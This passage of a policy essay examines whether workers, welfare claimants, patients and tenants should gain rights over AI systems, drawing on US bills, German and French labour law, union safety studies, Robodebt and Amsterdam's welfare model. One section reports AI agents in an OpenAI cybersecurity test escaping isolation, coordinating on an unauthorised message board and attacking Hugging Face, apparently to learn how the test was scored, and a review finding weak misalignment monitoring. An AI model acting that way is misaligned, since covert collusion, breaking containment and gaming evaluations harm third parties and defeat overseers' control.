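| Body | Who speaks for affected groups | Information | Voice | Binding vote | Standing | Stop power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU advisory forum | Some of the 174 appointed members | What officials share | Yes, mainly on request | No | No | No |
| Canada's AI and Labour Advisory Council | 12 unions | What ministers share | Yes | No | No | No |
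| UN scientific panel | Nobody; the members are experts | Published reports | No | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Groups that attend | Open discussion | Yes | No | No | No |
| Australia's planned regulator | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Members of Congress have made three major proposals to create one, but none has become law.

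Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce to write rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to evaluate developers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Anyone could comment on draft rules, as with most American regulation. Members of the public could also report incidents, according to the analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, but the bill did not protect whistleblowers, so an employee who reported a developer would be taking a risk.

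The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, so a claimant wrongly flagged by a welfare model would have nothing to report. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend a model, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains.

The July version would give affected groups little access to evidence or courts. According to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, it would exempt evaluators' reports from freedom of information requests. It would also give evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. It would prevent states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting by frontier developers, so states could not easily fill the gaps. The revised FRONTIER Act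 would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's comparison of the three proposals, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the second proposal, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

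None of the three appears to reserve a seat for unions, patients or any other affected group. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving them standing, because it could help injured people sue. A House Democrat proposed something similar in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The prospect of damages may make developers more careful, but people can claim them only after they have been harmed.

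The lack of seats for affected groups is understandable in bills that mainly address catastrophes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. These could affect everybody, and an elected government has a better claim to represent the whole population than any union or charity. That argument is much weaker for a system that ranks jobseekers or tenants, where a small group suffers most of the harm from mistakes.

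### The German right of consent

In Germany, an employer may need its employees' agreement before deploying an AI system. Employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's consent to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" as including any software capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Much workplace software records who did what and when, so the right covers far more than cameras and time clocks.

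Suppose a call centre wants to use software that analyses its agents' voices, and the works council refuses. The employer can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair who can cast the deciding vote. The board might allow the software for training, on condition that managers see no individual scores. Its decision replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach. If the employer switches the software on before the board decides, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. Of the five powers, the council has information, voice and standing, something close to a vote on the deployment, and a way to seek stop power through the court.

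Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Councils could already call in an expert when they needed one, but employers often disputed the need. The employer pays for the expert, though the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee or ask a court to decide.

These rights apply only where employees have elected a works council. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have one, but large companies usually do, so councils represent about two in five private-sector employees.

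A ruling by the Hamburg labour court in January 2024 exposed a gap in the right of consent. A medical technology company had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT through a web browser and issued guidelines for using it. Employees had to open their own accounts, pay any fees themselves and say when they had used AI in their work. The works council for the corporate group asked the court for an emergency order to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

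The court refused. It accepted that ChatGPT's provider might record what employees typed, but the employer had no access to those records, so it could not use them for monitoring. The browser also recorded activity, but the employer and the council had already agreed on rules for browsers. The council also argued that the guidelines regulated workplace conduct, another subject that requires its consent. The court held that the guidelines only told employees how to do their work.

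The ruling leaves the right intact for most systems that a company buys and runs itself. If the Hamburg employer had provided business accounts whose logs its managers could read, the council would have had a much stronger case. But the ruling also shows that the right was written to protect staff from monitoring, and a translation tool that records nothing about them can still make half of the translators redundant. For large job cuts, German law lets the council insist on a compensation plan but not forbid the cuts.

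### The French right to be consulted first

French employees have a right to delay a system but not to refuse it. In companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult an elected body, the social and economic committee, before it introduces new technology. The committee can appoint an expert, and the employer normally pays 80% of the cost. The committee usually has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert, and silence counts as a negative opinion. The employer can go ahead whatever the opinion, but only after the consultation ends.

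In early 2024 a company presented plans for several new AI applications to its committee. It later opened a consultation, but had meanwhile begun what it called a pilot phase. The committee went to court in Nanterre, near Paris, because the tools were in use before it had given its opinion. The company replied that it was only experimenting.

On 14 February 2025 the judge ruled for the committee, reasoning that the pilot was the first stage of the deployment because the employees concerned were already using the tools, at least in part. The judge ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 for each breach, and awarded the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

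The suspension would last until the committee gave its opinion or the time for consultation ran out. The company could then switch the tools back on unchanged, and the public record does not show whether it changed them after hearing the committee. The case shows that a French committee can temporarily stop a deployment, but not that it has leverage over the system employees eventually had to use.

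The ruling may matter more for how other employers plan their pilots. Later in 2025, courts in Créteil and Paris also required prior consultation over AI tools. A company that consults before the pilot can still change the contract or choose another supplier cheaply, so the committee's objections may carry more weight then. But Amsterdam's Participation Council gave its advice before the pilot, and the city still went ahead. If the French rule had applied there, it would have guaranteed the council a hearing but not changed the outcome.

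### What agreements on AI have changed

*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), published by the ILO, examines negotiations over AI on five continents.

The team found its cases at conferences and through snowball sampling, in which contacts recommend other contacts. It carried out 19 interviews and seven email exchanges between August 2024 and January 2025, mostly with worker representatives. It interviewed employers' representatives only in Brazil. People who attend conferences on bargaining over AI are more likely to know about a successful agreement than about a workplace where nobody bargained. The study is therefore a good source on what agreements can achieve, but not on how often they achieve it.

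German works councils have obtained some of the most detailed rules. At Deutsche Telekom, management consults the council before it buys new technology, and a joint committee decides whether the risk to employees calls for formal negotiations. Managers may see performance data only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own results, but team leaders may not ask for them. The company may not use speech analysis to monitor employees' emotions.

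In 2020, IBM's German subsidiary and its works council made an agreement that sorts AI systems by risk. It prohibits automated personnel decisions that take effect without human oversight, but permits training recommendations that only the employee and a direct supervisor can see. An ethics council with employee members hears complaints about AI tools and can correct the tools' recommendations. Works councillors at both companies told the researchers that the agreements had improved health and safety. But the councillors had negotiated those agreements, and the study did not measure injuries, stress or sick leave before and after.

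Boliden, a Swedish mining company, wanted to track miners' positions over wifi, which could help rescuers but would also let managers follow each worker. Under local agreements, the system shows each miner as an anonymous number. The company can reveal a miner's identity only in an emergency, and a union representative must enter a password to do it.

Employees can also win changes where the law gives them fewer rights. In 2018 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas, which represents more than 60,000 casino workers, negotiated contracts with 34 casino resorts. These contracts let the union bargain over new technology without waiting for them to expire. One employer then introduced an app that set the order in which housekeepers cleaned their rooms, which they had previously chosen themselves.

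The union used its contract to request and obtain the data the app had collected. A member's son wrote a program to search it, and within a couple of months the union had found hundreds of times when a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. Housekeepers documented the problem with the app's routes themselves, by writing down where it sent them and drawing maps of the zigzags. The union also used the contract to bring the app's developers to the bargaining table, where housekeepers showed them the maps. The employer agreed to give housekeepers back their discretion and to make violations of the workload limit easier to spot.

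A right to information can take years to enforce. In 2019, IBM Japan introduced software that assessed employees on 40 items for use in pay reviews. Its union asked which factors the software used, and the company refused to say. The union filed a complaint with a labour relations commission in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2024. IBM Japan agreed to tell the union how it used AI in pay reviews and to negotiate if questions arose about the method, but the settlement did not abolish the software's assessments.

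Some groups have resisted systems they had no right to bargain over. In the Indian state of Haryana, the government required community health workers to install an app that let managers monitor and control their phones. About 15,000 workers protested, and officials stopped forcing them to install it. At HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, unions physically obstructed a facial recognition system meant for about 18,000 subcontracted workers. The company pointed out that 93% of those workers had signed consent forms. The unions replied that managers had told workers they could lose their next contract if they refused. A court rejected the company's request for an order against the obstruction.

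Bank workers in South Africa had less success. Their union called a national strike in 2019 over job cuts and branch closures, which it blamed partly on the banks' use of AI, but a labour court blocked the strike. Later talks produced severance pay, a pay rise and new positions for staff who wanted to stay, but the union could not bargain over the technology or the decision to automate.

### Three conditions, and the problem of testing them

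Doellgast and colleagues name three conditions that make such negotiations more effective. The first is a limit on the employer's ability to avoid negotiating, for instance by dismissing staff or moving work to a contractor. A union can negotiate a retraining programme more easily if the company cannot replace workers instead of retraining them. The second is support for collective voice, such as consent rights, data protection law or a union strong enough to strike. The third is solidarity between secure and insecure workers, because companies often use the most intrusive monitoring on contractors and people in routine jobs.

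A dispute at KB Bank in South Korea shows how the third condition can make up for weakness in the others. After chatbots reduced customer calls by 30%, the bank planned to drop two contractors, and 240 call centre workers would have lost their jobs. The contractors employed the workers, so the bank could cut their jobs without dismissing anyone itself. Their union set up a protest tent outside the bank and won support from politicians, the press and the union of the bank's permanent staff. The bank kept both contracts.

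The three conditions are plausible, but the cases illustrate them more than they test them. Doellgast had set out the framework in an earlier book, and the team then used it to organise its findings. A proper test would compare similar employers that differed in only one condition, and would include places where workers tried to influence a system and failed. Without those comparisons, we can't rule out that a powerful union secured both the strong legal rights and the good agreement, and that the rights themselves added little.

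Formal rights alone are not sufficient. Doellgast and colleagues cite research on a German logistics company whose works council obtained limits on job losses and performance targets when management introduced automated warehouse software. Employees then had little part in implementing the software because management knew far more about it. Two other German works councils struggled to understand and monitor algorithmic systems, but unions gave them legal and technical help, and they used the 2021 law to bring in outside experts.

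### Could claimants, patients and tenants have similar rights?

Works councils protect the employees who elect them. In a German welfare office, for example, the council could object if software that scores applicants also timed each caseworker, but it would have no mandate to object to the applicants' scores.

German law forbids works councils to strike. Their power over monitoring technology comes from the rule that an employer needs either their agreement or a decision by the conciliation board. Welfare applicants cannot strike either, but a legislature could write a similar rule for a welfare office. Under such a rule, Amsterdam would have needed the Participation Council's agreement, or a ruling from a neutral board, before it tried Smart Check on live applications. The board might have allowed the pilot only if an independent auditor checked the results for bias every month.

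Works councils have an advantage that would be harder to copy, which is that the employer has reason to keep relations with them good. It needs its staff to cooperate with a new system and will have to deal with the same council over next year's shifts and holidays. Unions that can strike often support the council too. A welfare office depends much less on its applicants, many of whom will have stopped claiming by the following year.

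A claimants' council with a veto also raises a democratic objection, because it could overrule elected politicians on how to spend public money and look for fraud, whereas a company's works council limits a private employer. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed a similar problem in 1995, when it struck down parts of a state law that gave public employees' representatives extensive powers. It held that decisions with an important effect on the government's public duties must stay with people who answer to parliament.

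A legislature could meet this objection by letting elected politicians overrule the claimants' council if they voted in public and gave reasons. In Amsterdam, such a rule would have sent the pilot to the city council, which in fact had no vote on it. The claimants would have lost their veto, but the officials running the project would have needed a political decision to dismiss their objections.

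Patients in the Netherlands already have something like a works council. A law in force since 2020 requires most larger care providers to set up a client council that represents the people in their care. The provider needs the council's consent for certain decisions, including its general policy on quality and safety. If the council refuses, the provider can proceed only with permission from an independent committee. The law does not mention AI, so a council that wanted a say over software for ranking patients would first have to show that its powers covered the decision, and the Hamburg works council lost on a similar question.

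Dutch tenants have weaker rights. Landlords with at least 25 homes must inform tenants' organisations about changes in policy and listen to their advice, but may reject it. Even a right of consent would leave out many of the people whom housing software harms. An applicant whom a screening algorithm turns down never becomes a tenant and so cannot vote for the tenants' representatives. Patients whom a system keeps off a waiting list and jobseekers whom an employer never hires face the same problem. German law partly solves it for jobseekers by also requiring the works council's consent to an employer's guidelines on whom to hire, even if AI produces them.

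People outside an institution may be better served by a right to sue than by a seat on a body it must consult. In Massachusetts, rental applicants who used housing vouchers, a government subsidy, had no such seat at SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords. They brought a class action, arguing that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. In a settlement that a judge approved in 2024, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless outside experts had validated the score.

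The EU's AI Act also gives individuals some rights. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, which must take the complaint into account. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation using the system to explain its role in the decision. This right would have helped Amsterdam's applicants find out why the city was investigating them. However, the EU has moved to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

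Consumer associations can bring group actions over breaches of the AI Act, under an EU directive that covers consumers harmed by businesses. Tenants of a commercial landlord and patients who pay for private care could benefit. Welfare applicants probably could not, because a city that decides on benefits is not acting as a business.

A legislature that extended any of these rights would also have to decide who pays. German employers must pay for their works councils, including expert advice on AI, and cannot abolish them. Amsterdam's Participation Council lacked these protections.

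## Do affected groups find harms that regulators and companies miss?

The case for giving affected groups rights and money is stronger if these groups can find harms that officials and companies overlook. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) assume that they can in *The Last Vote*, a proposal for governing language models. The paper says, without testing the claim, that affected communities have experience of algorithmic harm that audits and simulations cannot capture, and it would allow these communities a veto for high-risk systems.

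To end a harm, somebody has to notice it, prove it to people who can act, and get them to stop it. A woman who never gets an interview may suspect an employer's screening software. To prove it unfair, she would need other applicants' results, and to stop it she would need a regulator or a court. The best evidence on whether organised groups help with these steps comes from workplace safety, which researchers have studied for decades.

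### Unions and safety inspections

American workers can ask the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to inspect their workplace. The agency needs their tips because it cannot visit most workplaces. Sojourner and Yang's *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* reports 83,380 inspections for 9.1 million private workplaces in 2014. At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected once every 109 years.

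*Individual Rights and Collective Agents* (Weil 2004) explains why workers complain less often than they should. Suppose bad ventilation costs each of 50 workers $100 a year in ill health, and a worker who reports it faces a risk of retaliation that she would pay $1,000 to avoid. A report would save the workforce $5,000 a year, but she would gain only $100 of that, so she stays silent. A union can consider the benefit to all 50 workers, learn the rules once on their behalf, and protect her job. A benefit claimant who suspects a scoring model is wrong faces a similar choice if she is afraid of annoying the office that pays her.

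An earlier study, *Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991), compared unionised and non-union manufacturing plants, using inspection records from 1985. Inspectors were more likely to visit the unionised plants and to have a workers' representative with them. They also cited more violations there and imposed higher penalties. The differences were large, but unions may not have caused them, because dangerous plants could attract both unions and inspectors.

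Sojourner and Yang dealt with this problem by studying close union votes at American workplaces. A plant where 52% of workers vote for a union probably has much the same hazards as one where 48% do, but only the first gets a union. Their sample covered 31,052 workplaces that voted between 1985 and 2009. A union victory led to about 7 extra inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, compared with an average of 30. The whole increase came from inspections that followed complaints. A union victory also made a union representative about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector.

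The numbers of narrow wins and narrow losses differed by more than chance would explain, so one side may sometimes have influenced the final count. But the two sets of workplaces looked alike before the votes, and leaving out the very closest elections gave similar results.

This is good evidence that unions help bring hazards to a regulator's attention, but much weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. Sojourner and Yang found no significant effect on injuries. Their injury records were incomplete, but they cite a 2018 study by Li, Rohlin and Singleton that used better accident data and found no significant effect either.

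### Why a safer mine can report more injuries

Coal mining offers stronger evidence of a safety benefit. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared unionised and non-union underground mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010, using data on each mine's geology, production and methods. The unionised mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than she would have expected without a union. They also reported more injuries in total.

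This is probably because miners in unionised mines report a larger share of their minor injuries. Suppose a unionised mine has 10 minor injuries and reports 9, while a non-union mine has 14 and reports 7. The unionised mine is safer but looks more dangerous in the records. Deaths and crushed limbs are harder to hide, so they give a fairer comparison.

Studies of mines in the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit from unions, or even more injuries where there was a union. *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?* (Donado 2013) notes that most research across the economy has similar findings for nonfatal injuries. But the results seem to depend heavily on which injuries are counted. *What Unions Do for Regulation* (Morantz 2017), a literature review, found that studies of deaths and severe injuries usually show a benefit from unions, while studies that count every injury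 tend not to.

The mining union's safety committees carried out their own inspections, accompanied federal inspectors and, in extreme cases, used a contractual right to shut down dangerous sections of a mine. Morantz's comparison cannot show which of these powers saved lives. Unionised mines may also have differed from non-union mines in ways she could not measure.

### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

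A randomised trial avoids that last problem. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 garment workers, Bangladesh required factories to have joint worker-manager safety committees. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2024) worked with 29 international clothing buyers, including Walmart and Target, that had promised to enforce the rule on their suppliers. The trial covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. In a randomly chosen half of the factories, the buyers gave committee members some training and then monitored the factory closely for six months.

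The committees in these factories met more often and assessed more risks. An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the median to about the 56th percentile. In the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16%. Injuries in the official registers rose slightly, mainly because of minor ones, which fits the pattern in the mines. Boudreau found no harm to wages or employment and no significant loss of productivity.

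The committees apparently helped mainly by getting information from the factory floor to managers who could use it. Their minutes became longer and included more plans for action, and workers seemed to report more safety problems, although that estimate was imprecise. She found little sign that workers had gained bargaining power.

Four or five months later, the safety gain was no longer statistically significant. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The trial was too small to measure deaths or severe injuries. Its committees also had the backing of powerful customers, so committees without such support might achieve less.

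Other research suggests that safety committees often depend on unions to be effective. Morantz's review cites a study of British manufacturers in which the committees had no significant effect on injuries unless unions were involved. *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?* (Weil 1999) found that when Oregon made safety committees compulsory in 1991, enforcement rose mainly in unionised workplaces. Sweden is a partial exception. Its regional safety representatives improve conditions even in small firms with very few union members, but these representatives have the support of national unions and may enter any small workplace with at least one union member.

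### From blocked exits to biased scores

A garment worker can see that a fire exit is locked and recognise the danger without knowing what happens in other factories. Some AI systems produce hazards of this kind. The Las Vegas housekeepers could see that their app was sending them on zigzag routes, and they could draw maps of the problem. The safety research probably applies well to such systems. It suggests that staff will find real problems if they have a representative on site, protection from retaliation, and a manager or inspector able to act on what they report.

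It carries over less well to a model that scores people who never meet, because each of them sees only one decision and cannot tell whether it was typical. But the Swedish arrangement could be adapted. A national claimants' organisation could employ a few trained representatives with the right to enter any welfare office that used a scoring model, inspect its records and talk to applicants.

Regulators might welcome help from affected groups. In a 2024 rule on who may accompany its inspectors, OSHA concluded that employee representation was critically important for getting the information it needed about hazards, though this is the agency's judgement rather than a measurement. The rule lets workers choose an outsider whose technical knowledge or language skills would help the inspection. Claimants facing a statistical model would also need technical and language help.

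### What Amsterdam's claimants foresaw

Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check more than a year before the city tried it on live applications, so we can compare its objections with what happened. The pilot could not test the complaint about age discrimination, because the developers had already removed age from the model. But the council was right to doubt that the model was worth the intrusion, since the model turned out no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The council had no test results when it reached that view, and relied on its members' knowledge of what an investigation is like and how few applicants break the rules. The city was still optimistic when the pilot began, and its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed its own analysis of bias among the advantages of the new approach.

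But the council did not discover the bias against women and Dutch nationals that appeared in live use. It could not have, because finding that bias required the city's records of whom the model flagged and what investigators later concluded about them. The journalists who checked the city's results had no seat on any committee, but the city had given them several versions of the model and data on real applicants after a public records request, according to the Pulitzer Center.

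The claimants had therefore noticed a risk, but it took people with data to prove a harm. The city would probably have found the bias without the council, since it had planned to evaluate the pilot, but the council gave it an early warning. The alderman stopped the pilot 20 months after the council had advised against the project. In those months the city spent money on development and exposed nearly 1,600 applications to a faulty model.

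### Robodebt: almost three years of complaints

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed far more people, and they noticed quickly. The scheme looked for benefit recipients who had under-reported their earnings by comparing the income they had declared each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

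Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of income for each fortnight she was on benefits, although she had earned nothing in that time, and would bill her for some of those benefits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advise internally that averaging would not comply with social security law |
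| September 2016 | The automated scheme is running at full scale |
| December 2016 | Complaints surge, and the #NotMyDebt campaign soon begins to collect people's stories |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging alone cannot establish a debt |
| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends putting the scheme on hold |
| February 2019 | Victoria Legal Aid brings a test case in the Federal Court |
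| 19 November 2019 | The government stops raising debts on the basis of averaging alone |
| 27 November 2019 | The Federal Court declares that Deanna Amato, another Legal Aid client, did not owe her debt |

The government gave in almost three years after complaints surged and 32 months after Carney's ruling. In 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

People had noticed the harm within months, and Carney had accepted their legal argument soon afterwards. But a person with standing could win her own case without changing the scheme. Carney's ruling applied to only one person, and tribunal decisions at that level were not public. An appeal could have led to a public precedent, but the department did not appeal, and it kept using averaging for everyone else. In the 2019 test case, it cancelled the woman's debt before the court could rule.

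Access to internal documents could have made a bigger difference than a seat on an advisory council, which might not have helped because the department already had thousands of complaints. The public learned the full history of the 2014 legal advice only through a royal commission, which reported in 2023. A representative who had seen that advice in 2016 could have taken it straight to court. The power to have a court suspend the scheme, as French employees' committees have done with AI tools, would also have been more useful than another hearing.

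Robodebt was a simple automated calculation that did not use machine learning. Anyone who had kept their old payslips could show where it went wrong. It is therefore poor evidence that claimants could find faults in a machine-learning model, whose score they cannot recalculate themselves. It is much better evidence about what happens after people find an error. If officials could ignore an error this easy to explain for almost three years, they could ignore a subtle statistical one for longer.

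### Small differences and secret scores

Many harms from AI are invisible to any one person. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of men and 13% of women. In a pilot with 800 of each, it would wrongly flag about 80 men and 104 women. No woman could infer the disparity from her own case, and a support group with 20 female members would expect an average of 2.6 wrong flags, compared with 2 at the men's rate.

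Even the organisation running the pilot might not be sure that the model treats men and women differently. If it treated them equally, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The organisation would need about 1,770 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Claimants could never collect that many cases by word of mouth, but a national benefits agency has them in its files.

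People also cannot object to a system they have never heard of. Rotterdam used a model to score its welfare recipients for fraud risk. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the model gave worse scores to people who spoke little Dutch or seemed shy to their social worker. Recipients did not know whether the model had flagged them, or why, so they might have blamed an investigation on bad luck or a hostile official.

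Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that Rotterdam admitted it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. The people affected in both places lacked the data that the city and the agency held.

### Failures inside AI companies

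The most hidden failures happen before a system reaches the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

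Hugging Face could have detected an intruder in its own systems, but it could not have seen the message board, counted the agents or read their reasoning. Those details change what a regulator should worry about, because hundreds of agents coordinating in secret are a different problem from one agent finding a security hole.

Access to unpublished evidence also changed METR's view of Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the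 public version, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

An outsider who read only the public version would therefore have formed too favourable a picture. Even METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In a report published in November 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement.

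METR's staff are technical experts who do not represent patients, claimants or workers, so their reviews are evidence for giving outsiders access but not for giving affected groups seats. A union delegate with the same files might have needed METR's help to understand them. She could still have insisted on an independent review and asked what the failures meant for the people she represented.

Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), who support public participation in AI, write in *Participatory AI* that cost and scale realistically prevent any community-based process from taking part in training the largest models. They see more opportunity when an organisation adapts such a model for local use. They also cite research that found most participation in AI projects starts after developers have made the main design decisions.

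### How many complaints are false alarms?

Groups that find more real harms may also raise more false alarms. Weil warns that a union might file safety complaints to put pressure on an employer during a pay dispute. Sojourner and Yang found that unions brought in more inspectors, and that inspectors cited about two more violations a year for every 100 workplaces. The share of inspections that found at least one violation did not change. If many of the extra complaints had been baseless, that share should have fallen. This test is imperfect because an inspector who finds nothing wrong with the machine in the complaint may still cite a blocked exit.

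The rate of false alarms could be higher for AI, because people find it hard to tell a wrong decision from a correct but unwelcome one. Suppose a benefits office uses a model in 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. If 30 of the people wronged complain, along with 2% of the people whose decisions were correct, the office gets 228 complaints, and only 13% of them are justified.

An auditor who checked 228 decisions at random would expect to find only two errors, while the complaints would lead her to 30. Complaints can therefore help find errors even when most of them are mistaken. They are a poor measure of how common errors are, because 70 of the people wronged did not complain, and those 70 might include many of the people with the poorest command of the language or the greatest fear of the office.

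### Could other channels find as much?

Complaints offices, incident databases and audits don't need a tripartite board, but the American inspection data suggest that a right to complain is more effective when people have an organisation to represent them. Although workers at non-union plants could already call OSHA, complaints led to more inspections after a union won an election. At the ILO, too, most comments that reach the Committee of Experts come from workers' organisations.

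This evidence supports organised representation close to the harm, but not seats on a national board. The mining committees and Bangladesh's safety committees worked on site, where their members could see the hazards. A delegate who attends four meetings a year in a capital city would find fewer problems herself, though she could demand that local representatives get access.

Incident databases include only harms that someone has noticed and reported. They can show that the same fault has occurred in several places, which a single victim could not know. But they would have the same problem Morantz found in the mines, where better reporting looked like worse safety. A hospital that encouraged its nurses to report every software error might appear more dangerous than one that discouraged them. To compare the two, a regulator would also need to know how often each used the software, and would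 do best to focus on severe harms that are hard to hide.

Independent audits are the best of these tools for finding statistical disparities, since an auditor can examine thousands of decisions at once. They would probably have found the biases in Rotterdam and Amsterdam without help from claimants. But somebody has to order the audit, and in Rotterdam nobody did. The auditor must also decide what to test, and one who compared only men with women and citizens with foreigners could miss a penalty for seeming shy, which a welfare recipient might think to ask about.

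Affected people's experience and data from the system are more useful together. The casino workers' union in Las Vegas got its evidence by combining members' experience with the app's data. A claimants' organisation could do the same if it had the right to require an audit, suggest what the auditor should test and see the results.

Nobody appears to have measured how much this would add. A government could find out with a trial like Boudreau's. It could require audits at 80 welfare offices that use scoring models. At half of them, chosen at random, it could also give claimants' representatives access to the records and a say in what the auditors test. After a year, it could compare how many confirmed errors each group of offices found, how quickly they corrected them, and how much time they spent on complaints that revealed no error.

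## Do seats for affected groups mainly slow decisions?

Officials spend time on complaints that reveal no error, and the other rights of affected groups can also slow decisions. The delay can hurt people. If a hospital waits six months for patients' representatives to approve software that spots strokes sooner, some strokes during those months will be spotted later than they could have been.

### What another veto does

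Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. His theory predicts which changes can pass when more people have to agree.

Suppose the law requires staff at a benefits office to check 40 of every 100 automated decisions. The government, a claimants' organisation and the software supplier each prefer a different number, and each would accept any number closer to its preference than 40 is. The government wants 60, so it would accept anything between 40 and 80. The claimants' organisation wants 70, so it would accept anything between 40 and 100. The supplier wants 45, so it would accept only numbers between 40 and 50.

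| Who must agree | New rules that can pass |
|---|---|
| Government | 40 to 80 |
| Government and claimants | 40 to 80 |
| Government, claimants and supplier | 40 to 50 |

Adding a veto player can shrink this range but never enlarge it. The claimants' veto makes no difference here because they would accept everything the government would. The supplier's veto rules out most of the reform. If the supplier wanted 30 instead of 45, it would accept nothing above 40, and no change could pass. With two issues, each range on the line becomes a circle on a map, and only rules inside all the circles can pass.

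By the same arithmetic, a veto for claimants protects existing safeguards. Suppose a new government wants staff to check only 10 decisions in every 100. Acting alone, it could cut the requirement to anything between 0 and 40, but if the claimants have a veto, it can't cut it at all. Tsebelis takes no side on whether such stability is good, since that depends on whether someone likes the current policy. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, a paper on political institutions, describes the usual view that more veto players make a government's commitments more credible but its policies harder to adapt. Claimants have reason to want a credible promise of human checks, but a rule that nobody can change may be a poor fit for next year's software.

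An advisory seat does not give its holder a veto. Tsebelis does not count Austria's upper chamber as a veto player, because the lower chamber can eventually overrule it. By the same reasoning, Amsterdam's Participation Council and the EU's advisory forum cannot block anything, although consulting them takes time. The 2012 deadlock at the ILO showed that employers and workers can each veto the Conference Committee's list of cases. Neither group can veto a convention.

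The theory is about which changes can pass, not how long they take. A veto player who wants roughly what the others want may agree in an afternoon, while a purely advisory council can take a year to give its opinion.

### How long the ILO takes

The ILO usually needs more than three years to turn a subject on its agenda into a convention:

| Convention | On the agenda | Adopted | In force | Agenda to adoption | Agenda to force |
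|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 182, worst forms of child labour | March 1996 | June 1999 | November 2000 | 3 years 3 months | 4 years 8 months |
| Maritime Labour Convention | March 2001 | February 2006 | August 2013 | 4 years 11 months | 12 years 5 months |
| No. 189, domestic workers | March 2008 | June 2011 | September 2013 | 3 years 3 months | 5 years 6 months |
| No. 190, violence and harassment | November 2015 | June 2019 | June 2021 | 3 years 7 months | 5 years 7 months |
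| No. 193, platform work | March 2023 | June 2026 | December 2027 at the earliest | 3 years 3 months | 4 years 9 months at the earliest |

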